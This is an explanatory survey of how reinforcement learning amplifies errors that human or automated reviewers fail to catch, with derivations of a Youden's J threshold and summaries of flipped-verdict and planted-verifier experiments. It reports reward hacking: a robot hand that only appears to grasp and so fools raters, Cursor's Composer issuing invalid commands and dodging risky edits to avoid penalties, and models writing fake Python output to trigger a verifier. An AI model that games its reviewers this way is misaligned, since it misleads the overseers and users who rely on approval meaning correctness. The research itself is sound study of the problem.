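# Feedback loops in reinforcement learning when reviewers cannot detect a model's errors

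## What is the feedback loop between a model and the reviewers who correct it?

Developers train large language models partly by having a reviewer judge their answers, then training the model to produce more of the kind the reviewer approves. The reviewer may be a person, another AI model or a program such as a suite of software tests. A harmful feedback loop can arise when the reviewer cannot tell some kind of wrong answer from a right one. The reviewer approves the mistake, training makes it more common, and the reviewer keeps approving it, so approval rises while the answers get worse.

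The feedback loop can start with a missed error in a short program. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a request to ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". It passes the obvious tests, because it opens a file in that directory but not one in "/home". However, it also opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", because that path starts with the same characters. In this case, a second model trained to criticise code reported the fault. If a busy reviewer had instead tried two files and approved the function, training on that approval would have made the model more likely to write similar functions.

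Approvals of this sort get into real training data. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran their critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it is not the error rate for all approved answers.

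### How a verdict becomes training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score doesn't include an explanation of what was good about the output.

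One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train a reasoning model. For each question it sampled 16 outputs and computed an "advantage" for each one from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive advantage makes an output more probable. If the reviewer approves four of 16 versions of the file function (reward 1) and rejects twelve (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each approved version gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If one of the four approved versions has the "/safedir" fault, it gets the same +1.73 as the three sound ones. If all 16 versions have the fault later in training and all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and that question no longer changes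 the policy.

DeepSeek-AI's first model trained for 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or more than five million outputs in total. People cannot read that many, so developers need a way to score outputs that takes less human effort.

Learning from human feedback gets them from a reward model. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each clip a total score $R$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

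$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The policy trains against these scores while people continue to compare new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3. Contractors ranked its outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. The policy then trained on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, so its scores at that stage were predictions of what a reviewer would have preferred.

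Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without a reward model. They can use a verifier, an automated reviewer that passes or fails an answer by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests. DeepSeek-AI chose such checks for mathematics and code because it had found reward models susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. It still used reward models for general requests, and trained the one for helpfulness on judgements from one of its own earlier models. Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that a checker that matches text may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and reports unit tests that accept incorrect programs.

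### Three rewards and two kinds of error

All these methods involve three quantities that are easy to confuse. The true reward is the score an output would get from someone who knew whether it was correct. The verdict is the reviewer's actual judgement. The training reward is the number that training increases, either the verdict itself or a reward model's prediction of it. For the file function, the true reward is 0 but the busy reviewer's verdict is 1. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the general problem as sorting outputs into two classes with access only to proxies for the ground truth.

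More comparisons can narrow the gap between the reviewers' verdict and the training reward, but not the gap between the verdict and the truth, because a reward model that predicted reviewers perfectly would reproduce all their mistakes. The true reward also depends on what the designer decides to count as success. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached by flawed steps is a success if only the answer matters, but an error wrongly approved if the reasoning was supposed to be valid.

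A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. Here are invented counts for 1,000 programs:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 540 | 60 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Program is wrong | 120 (false positives) | 280 | 400 |

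The reviewer accepts 120 of 400 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 30%, and rejects 60 of 600 correct ones, a false negative rate of 10%. It therefore accepts correct programs 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This difference is known as Youden's J, and the reviewer looks fairly useful by this measure.

The summary can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong programs have the "/safedir" fault, and that the reviewer accepts 95 of them but only 25 of the other 300. The reviewer then accepts 95% of programs with that fault, compared with 90% of correct programs. Such a fault is a blind spot, meaning a class of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts about as often as correct ones, or more often.

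### How the loop closes

Reviewers' blind spots can create a feedback loop in four ways. Training reinforces the mistakes reviewers approve, the model drifts towards outputs they judge inaccurately, approved outputs become data for later training, and reviewers adjust their standards to what they keep seeing. These can happen separately, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Reinforcement is the best-understood part of the loop. If we keep the invented counts and each round of training makes the policy imitate only the accepted outputs, each class of output grows or shrinks according to its acceptance rate. After one round, correct programs rise from 60% of the output to 82%, programs with the "/safedir" fault rise from 10% to 14%, and everything else falls from 30% to 4%. The training largely succeeds at first, and accuracy peaks at 84% after the second round. Accuracy then falls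 to 78% after ten rounds and 49% after 34, by which time the fault is more common than correct code. Approval rises throughout, from 66% to 93%.

In real training, however, a policy cannot always produce a given fault, and developers may stop long before the thirty-fourth round. Developers also commonly penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, though DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. These details do not change the direction of the effect. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. Because the analysis holds for any yes-or-no reward, they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

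In the same counts, the overall false positive rate rises from 30% to 77% after one round, even though the reviewer is no worse than before, because most of the wrong programs that remain are of the kind the reviewer misses. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date during it. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. That comparison is between models, and they note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so how much the rate changes within a single training run is still poorly measured.

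This drift has occurred in a commercial product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding tool Cursor turned users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. The pipeline discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The developers caught this through monitoring and corrected both problems. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit becomes a bug report. That seems right for faults that users notice or that change a monitored metric, but the "/safedir" fault would do neither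 until someone attacked it.

When developers reuse approved outputs or the models trained on them, reviewers' approvals affect later rounds of training. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then using them to train a new reward model and a new policy, though most of their own comparisons came from earlier, supervised models. DeepSeek-AI sampled outputs, kept the ones that passed and used them in a later round of fine-tuning. New feedback often helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. New comparisons can correct such a failure because a person watching can see it, but they cannot correct a fault that the person would approve again.

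Reviewers' judgments can also change as they see more of a model's work. In the user study of *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets, and five of them reinterpreted their criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two had initially required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs they wanted to require only that most were. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, and written comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the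 explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and some or all of the extra approval may have been deserved if the agents improved.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people judge whether arrays of twelve faces, shown for half a second, looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. When new participants saw the network's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. Because the right answers were known, we know this shift was an increase in error. An accurate AI system, by contrast, improved people's judgement. The task was artificial, and participants were taking advice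 on snap judgements rather than approving finished work, so the experiment doesn't show whether professional code reviewers would shift in the same way.

A single labelling mistake need not start a feedback loop. If a reviewer approves a bad program by accident, training reinforces it once, and the next time a similar program comes up the reviewer rejects it and training pushes back. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors, which depend only on whether the output is correct, mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Systematic errors recur whenever the feature that causes them appears. Even a lasting bias in the labels does not always grow. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on accurate labels with 3% switched towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias without amplifying it. The larger bias appeared when the labels were noisy.

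### Where the worry comes from

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard early example, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, which fooled the people comparing the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The training method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but this error was not random, because the same camera angle would produce it every time.

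Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the robot hand as an example of failures that occur because reviewers lack information. They call this problem tractable, since developers can in principle show reviewers everything the policy has access to. When reviewers have the information and still judge badly, they call the problem fundamental. They cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Better displays will not fix this second problem, and Casper and colleagues think a full solution would mean no longer using human feedback the way these methods do.

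The file function falls somewhere between the two. The reviewer could see all the code, but one more test file would have exposed the fault. Casper and colleagues call the boundary soft and acknowledge that a lack of time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing information.

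## How wrong can reviewers be before training makes a model worse?

A reviewer can make many random mistakes before training makes a model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that training with GRPO improves a model whenever the reviewer accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, even by a small margin, and makes it worse when the reverse is true. The difference between these two acceptance rates is called Youden's J, so the threshold is J = 0. The derivation also gives the speed of the change, which matters for interpreting the experiments.

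### Deriving the threshold

Take one question that the policy answers many times, and let $p$ be the share of its answers that are wrong. The reviewer accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, so $J = a - b$. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The average reward $q$ and the spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$ are then

$$q = a(1-p) + bp = a - Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

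A correct answer earns $a$ on average and a wrong one earns $b$. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, so the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{a-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{b-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The difference between them is $J/\sigma$. General leniency doesn't affect this difference, because raising every answer's score by the same amount raises the average by that amount too.

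To turn this into a change in $p$, Rad and colleagues describe the policy's tendency to answer wrongly by a single number $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each sampled answer moves $z$ by its advantage times the effect of $z$ on that answer's log-probability, which is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a correct one. Averaging over both kinds, with a learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$\Delta z = \eta\left[p(1-p)A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{correct}}\right] = -\eta\,p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

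A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right is positive except $J$ and the minus sign, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of wrong answers rises or falls. The share falls towards zero when $J$ is positive and rises towards one when $J$ is negative. When $J$ is zero, the share doesn't change on average, though the policy still drifts a little because each update uses a finite sample of answers.

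Real policies can be right in several ways and wrong in many. Rad and colleagues extend the equation to that case and find that the variety changes the speed of learning but not its direction. However, when $J$ is above zero, the most common correct method crowds out the other correct ones.

### Two reviewers compared

Suppose half of the answers to a question are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The reviewer's $J$ is 0.5, and it accepts 55% of answers overall. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.50, so an accepted answer gets an advantage of +0.90 and a rejected one gets −1.11. On average, correct answers get about +0.50 and wrong ones about −0.50. A perfect reviewer would give them +1 and −1, so this reviewer pushes the model in the right direction, but half as strongly.

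In a numerical solution of the equation, training with this reviewer takes about 2.3 times as many steps as training with a perfect one to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 4.6 times as many to reach 1%. The gap widens because a perfect reviewer's verdicts become nearly uniform as the policy improves, so their spread shrinks and a rare mistake gets a very large negative advantage. The imperfect reviewer keeps rejecting a fifth of the correct answers, so its verdicts stay more spread out and a rare mistake gets a smaller negative advantage.

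A reviewer that accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones has $J = -0.2$. When half of the answers are wrong, it accepts 50% of all answers, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer gets −1. The average advantage is then −0.2 for correct answers and +0.2 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers more common. Their share grows from 50% to 90% in about six times as many steps as training with a perfect reviewer would need to cut it to 10%.

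Overall acceptance, $q = a - Jp$, rises in both cases. It climbs from 55% towards 80% under the first reviewer as wrong answers disappear, and from 50% towards 60% under the second as wrong answers replace correct ones. A developer who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell whether the model is getting better or worse.

The share of correct verdicts is not a much better guide. If 90% of answers are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its $J$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. If 90% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who accepts 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones is right only 44% of the time, but its $J$ is 0.2, so the policy should still improve, though slowly. No reviewer can help if the policy never produces a correct answer, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

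### The threshold in a real training run

Rad and colleagues tested the result on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 problems with eight answers to each. They treated the verdicts of the test suites as the truth, then flipped them at random at chosen rates, separately for each answer. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. These are the averages of five runs for each setting:

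| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In every row, accuracy moved in the direction the equation predicts, but it fell much faster than predicted when $J$ was slightly below zero. On a question where 87% of answers are wrong, the push at $J = -0.1$ should be about an eighth as strong as the push from the reviewer that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at $J = -0.1$ and rose by only 3.2 points with the other reviewer. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a failing policy may write longer answers. Their software gave no reward to answers that ran past the length limit, so longer answers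 would have lowered $J$ further.

The paper's stronger claim is that for any $J$ above zero, errors slow learning but do not change the policy's final accuracy. The experiment could not settle this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores were still well apart. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the scores would have ended up.

### Other experiments with flipped verdicts

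If a researcher flips each verdict with probability $f$, both error rates equal $f$ and $J = 1 - 2f$. Training should therefore work as long as fewer than half of the verdicts are flipped.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, came close to that limit. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every verdict on some of the questions, marking correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. With 40% of questions flipped ($J = 0.2$), accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean verdicts. At 50%, training failed. They used PPO, an older method that estimates a baseline with a second network instead of a group average, so the threshold does not seem specific to GRPO.

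The 72% is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks. In the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and it still peaked at 70.21%. They conclude that training mostly draws out reasoning the model had already learned. If so, the score is a poor measure of how much the policy learned from the noisy verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a result on the same test in which purely random rewards, which have a $J$ of zero, raised the score of a related Qwen model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. Some suspect that the model had already seen the test, because it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first part of their text.

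Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. They attributed this to the model's weak reasoning. That may be right, but if weak reasoning had only slowed learning, accuracy would have stayed near its starting point. The equation describes the average effect of many small updates, and Lv and colleagues sampled only four answers per question. When correct answers are rare, random variation between updates could plausibly outweigh a weak signal, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

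Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, that training on basic Python problems tolerated considerable error in the verdicts. In their main experiment, they flipped all the verdicts in a group together. Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached without flips when the flip rate was 20% or lower. The score was two points lower at a rate of 30%, and it dropped substantially from 40% onwards. But they had only 90 validation problems, and their interval for the effect at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

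The harm from flips depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips on individual answers to do little except slow training. Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips were more harmful. At a 10% error rate, errors shared across a group lowered two models' best scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while errors drawn separately for each answer lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

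The difference may arise because flipping individual verdicts weakens the training signal more than flipping whole groups. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage $A$ exactly, so if a fraction $f$ of groups is flipped, the average signal is $(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$. At a 10% rate, 80% of the signal survives. Individual flips also widen the spread of rewards, which shrinks the advantages because they are divided by that spread. If one answer in 16 is wrong, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 4.1 with a perfect reviewer. Flipping 10% of groups reduces this gap to 3.3 on average, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts reduces it to 2.2. Individual flips can also make some answers look worse than others in a group where all of them are correct, which would otherwise produce no update.

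*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. The researchers flipped verdicts individually while training five small models on mathematics. The worst loss was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with a $J$ of 0.1. That is close to the threshold, but $J$ does not explain the other results. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives ($J = 0.3$), Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 on the same test. The most tolerant model here was a Llama, so the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw is probably not general to Llama models.

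### Why noise can lower the final score

These losses can be consistent with the claim that noise affects only the rate of learning, partly because training runs end. Suppose training with the $J = 0.5$ reviewer stops at the point where a perfect reviewer would have reduced wrong answers from 50% to 1%. The policy trained by the imperfect reviewer still gets about 6% wrong. With more training it would reach the same error rate, but a comparison of the two finished models shows a loss of five points.

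A second reason is the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy before training, which the equation above leaves out. With the penalty, the policy stops changing where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that there is exactly one such resting point. The policy there is better than the reference model if $J$ is above zero, the same if $J$ is zero, and worse if $J$ is below zero. The penalty thus keeps accuracy from falling to zero with a misleading reviewer, but also from reaching 100% with a noisy, useful one. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors make the policy at the resting point strictly worse than it would be with error-free verdicts.

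They mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the spread. Dropping the spread from their formula gives a simple expression for the final share of wrong answers, $p^*$:

$$\frac{1-p^*}{p^*} = \frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{J/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's share of wrong answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and $\beta$ is such that training with a perfect reviewer would raise its accuracy to 95%. With the same $\beta$, a reviewer with a $J$ of 0.5 would raise it to 81%, and one with a $J$ of 0.1 to only 57%. Further training would not help, because the policy would already have converged.

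How much of a real loss this explains depends on $\beta$. If the penalty is very weak compared with $J$, even the noisy resting point is close to perfect, and a low score must have another cause, such as too few steps. Gupta and Joshi use the penalty and the number of steps to reconcile the studies. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and applied a penalty, whereas Rad and colleagues and Lv and colleagues applied no penalty. Gupta and Joshi add that El Mansouri and colleagues left out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy score by about six points. This seems a fair account of why the studies differ, but it does not explain why Qwen3-4B lost so much more than Llama-3.2-3B within a single study.

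### Why false positives can cost more than false negatives

In the table from Rad and colleagues, two reviewers with the same $J$ of 0.3 produced different results. The policy reached 16.0% with a strict reviewer that rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and 14.6% with a lenient reviewer that accepted every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors decline late in training. But they show that wrong answers eventually fall in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the reviewer never rejects a correct answer, and only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. By their own formulas, the lenient reviewer should have done better.

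The spread of rewards, $\sigma$, is a better explanation. The gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$. Most of this model's answers were wrong at the start of training, and the strict reviewer rejected nearly all of its answers, so the spread was small and the gap was 1.56. The lenient reviewer's verdicts were more mixed, so the spread was larger, and the gap was 0.68.

In a group of eight answers with one correct, the strict reviewer usually rejects all eight, which leaves the model unchanged. When it accepts one, that answer is correct and gets an advantage of +2.65. The lenient reviewer always accepts the correct answer but typically accepts five wrong ones too, and all six get +0.58. Averaged over many such groups, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is 0.91 under the strict reviewer and 0.67 under the lenient one. These two gaps are closer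 together than the large-group formula gives, which better fits the modest difference in the results.

By the same formula, the order reverses once more than half of the answers are correct. With 80% correct, the gap is 0.70 under the strict reviewer and 1.26 under the lenient one. Random false positives therefore do more harm than random false negatives on hard problems, where most attempts fail, but should do less harm on easy ones. Rad and colleagues tested only hard problems. The difference also arises only when errors are drawn separately for each answer. Plesner and colleagues show that if one random draw decides the errors for a whole group of answers, swapping the false positive and false negative rates does not change the learning signal.

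### The assumption behind the threshold

All of this assumes that errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that moderate amounts of random error mostly delayed learning on arithmetic problems, consistent with the theory. The two error rates stay constant during training when errors are random, so a developer could measure $J$ once at the start and rely on it. Egashira and colleagues found that early error rates no longer predict the outcome when errors depend on some other feature of the answer.

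The invented counts for the "/safedir" fault show how the prediction fails. The reviewer in that example starts with a $J$ of 0.60, higher than that of either reviewer compared above. As programs with the fault come to make up most of the wrong ones, $J$ falls to 0.13 after one round of training and −0.03 after two. Accuracy begins to fall at that point.

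## Which reviewer errors does training amplify?

Training amplifies a reviewer's mistake when the reviewer repeatedly approves the same kind of wrong output and the policy produces it often enough to be rewarded for it. Random mistakes can do less harm even when they are much more frequent.

Egashira and colleagues define the difference exactly. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. If $c$ stands for the correctness of an output $y$ to a question $x$, a reviewer who makes only random errors satisfies

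$$P(\text{accept} \mid x, y) = P(\text{accept} \mid c)$$

The error is systematic if any other feature of the question or output changes its probability. For example, a tired reviewer who lets through one faulty program in ten, whatever the fault, makes random errors, while a reviewer who never notices a faulty path check makes systematic ones. Both might accept 10% of the faulty programs in a given batch. The tired reviewer's rate will stay at 10% during training, but the other reviewer's rate will rise if faulty path checks become a larger share of the faults.

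Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the reviewer. When Egashira and colleagues added a rule accepting any answer that contained the word "python", training ruined two base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word during training and learned about as well as it did with a perfect verifier.

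Errors in real verifiers look fairly systematic. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and found that a verifier's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. Eight verdicts this correlated carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strong for answers written as square roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with units, so the form of the answer probably triggers many of the errors. Differences in difficulty between problems could also produce some of the correlation, and Xin did not separate the two effects.

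### An illustration with three kinds of output

Suppose a policy's outputs start out 40% correct, 50% obviously wrong and 10% subtly wrong. The reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the subtly wrong ones. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. A simple model of training multiplies each share by $e$ to the power $sa$, where $a$ is the acceptance rate for that kind of output and $s$ is the amount of optimisation, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

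$$\text{new share}_i = \frac{\text{share}_i\; e^{s a_i}}{\sum_j \text{share}_j\; e^{s a_j}}$$

Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalizes moving away from the earlier policy. The previous section's formula for the final share of wrong answers is the special case with two kinds of output and $s = 1/\beta$. A larger $s$ can therefore represent either more training or a weaker penalty.

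| $s$ | Correct | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Approval | Current J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 55.5% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 69% | 11% | 20% | 84% | 0.21 |
| 5.6 | 74% | 2% | 24% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 30 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 93% | −0.05 |
| 60 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 94% | −0.05 |

Correctness peaks at about 74% near $s = 5.6$ and then falls far below its starting point, while approval rises the whole way. Differentiating the formula shows why. If $C$ is the share of correct outputs and $J$ is the reviewer's Youden's J on the current outputs, then

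$$\frac{dC}{ds} = C(1-C)\,J, \qquad \frac{d(\text{approval})}{ds} = \text{Var}(a)$$

Here $\text{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the acceptance rate across the current outputs. A variance is never negative, so approval cannot fall. Correctness rises only while $J$ is positive, and it peaks when $J$ reaches zero. Although $J$ starts at a healthy 0.58, it can still fall to zero because it averages over the wrong outputs, and training changes their mix. Subtle errors make up 17% of the wrong outputs at the start and 93% when correctness peaks.

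The improvement is much faster than the decline. Relative to correct outputs, obviously wrong ones halve with each unit of $s$, while subtly wrong ones take 14 units to double. A developer would do well here to stop training when progress levelled off, because continuing while approval was still rising slowly would eventually leave the model worse than it started.

A small change in how often the reviewer accepts subtle errors can also change the final level of correctness. If the reviewer accepted subtle errors as often as correct outputs, at 90%, correctness would level off at 80%. If it accepted 85% of subtle errors, correctness would eventually approach 100%. Few developers could measure a reviewer's acceptance rate for a rare kind of error precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

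In the illustration, the ratio between correct outputs and accepted wrong outputs stays fixed when both are accepted equally. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that gradient training generally changes this ratio. They analyse a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, so that both earn the same reward. For a policy with just one correct output, one accepted wrong output and one rejected output, the more common accepted output grows faster, because training samples it more often and so reinforces it more.

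In a neural network, pushing up one output also moves others. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the average directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely, and let $h$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that this share grows if and only if

$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + h\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term describes the feedback loop. It is never negative and, other things equal, grows as accepted errors become more common. The first term captures side effects. It is positive if updates that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour the accepted errors even more, and negative if learning the task tends to suppress those errors. When it is negative enough, the errors become less common relative to correct outputs, even though the verifier never rejects one.

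In their simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong. They also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Before GRPO, however, they had fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The experiment therefore shows that training can greatly amplify a mistake the model has already learned, but it doesn't measure how often a model would discover such a mistake on its own.

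### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues compared many types of error on one task, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They always knew the true answer, so they could track the true reward alongside the training reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step, using a close relative of GRPO. Each run had one planted error. They then tested the trained models on 500 new questions:

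| Planted error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
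| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes besides normal learning. In a delay, the true reward lags behind a run with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well short of that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, in these experiments to almost nothing. The boundaries are loose, since the researchers count one random error as a delay even though OLMo lost 13.5 points to it. But the gap between random and systematic false positives is large in both models. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

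When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then passed, so the four answers to a question usually had the same reward. Equal rewards made every advantage zero, which left no reward signal to learn from and caused the plateaus. The untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% with less random sampling, so a plateau in the sixties may represent little new skill at arithmetic.

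The results for the two trigger words are harder to explain, because the verifier treated both words identically. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then do the sum properly. With "python", they wrote code that looked like Python, followed by a made-up result in place of its output, instead of just adding the word to an ordinary solution. In the example from Egashira and colleagues, the model gives −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

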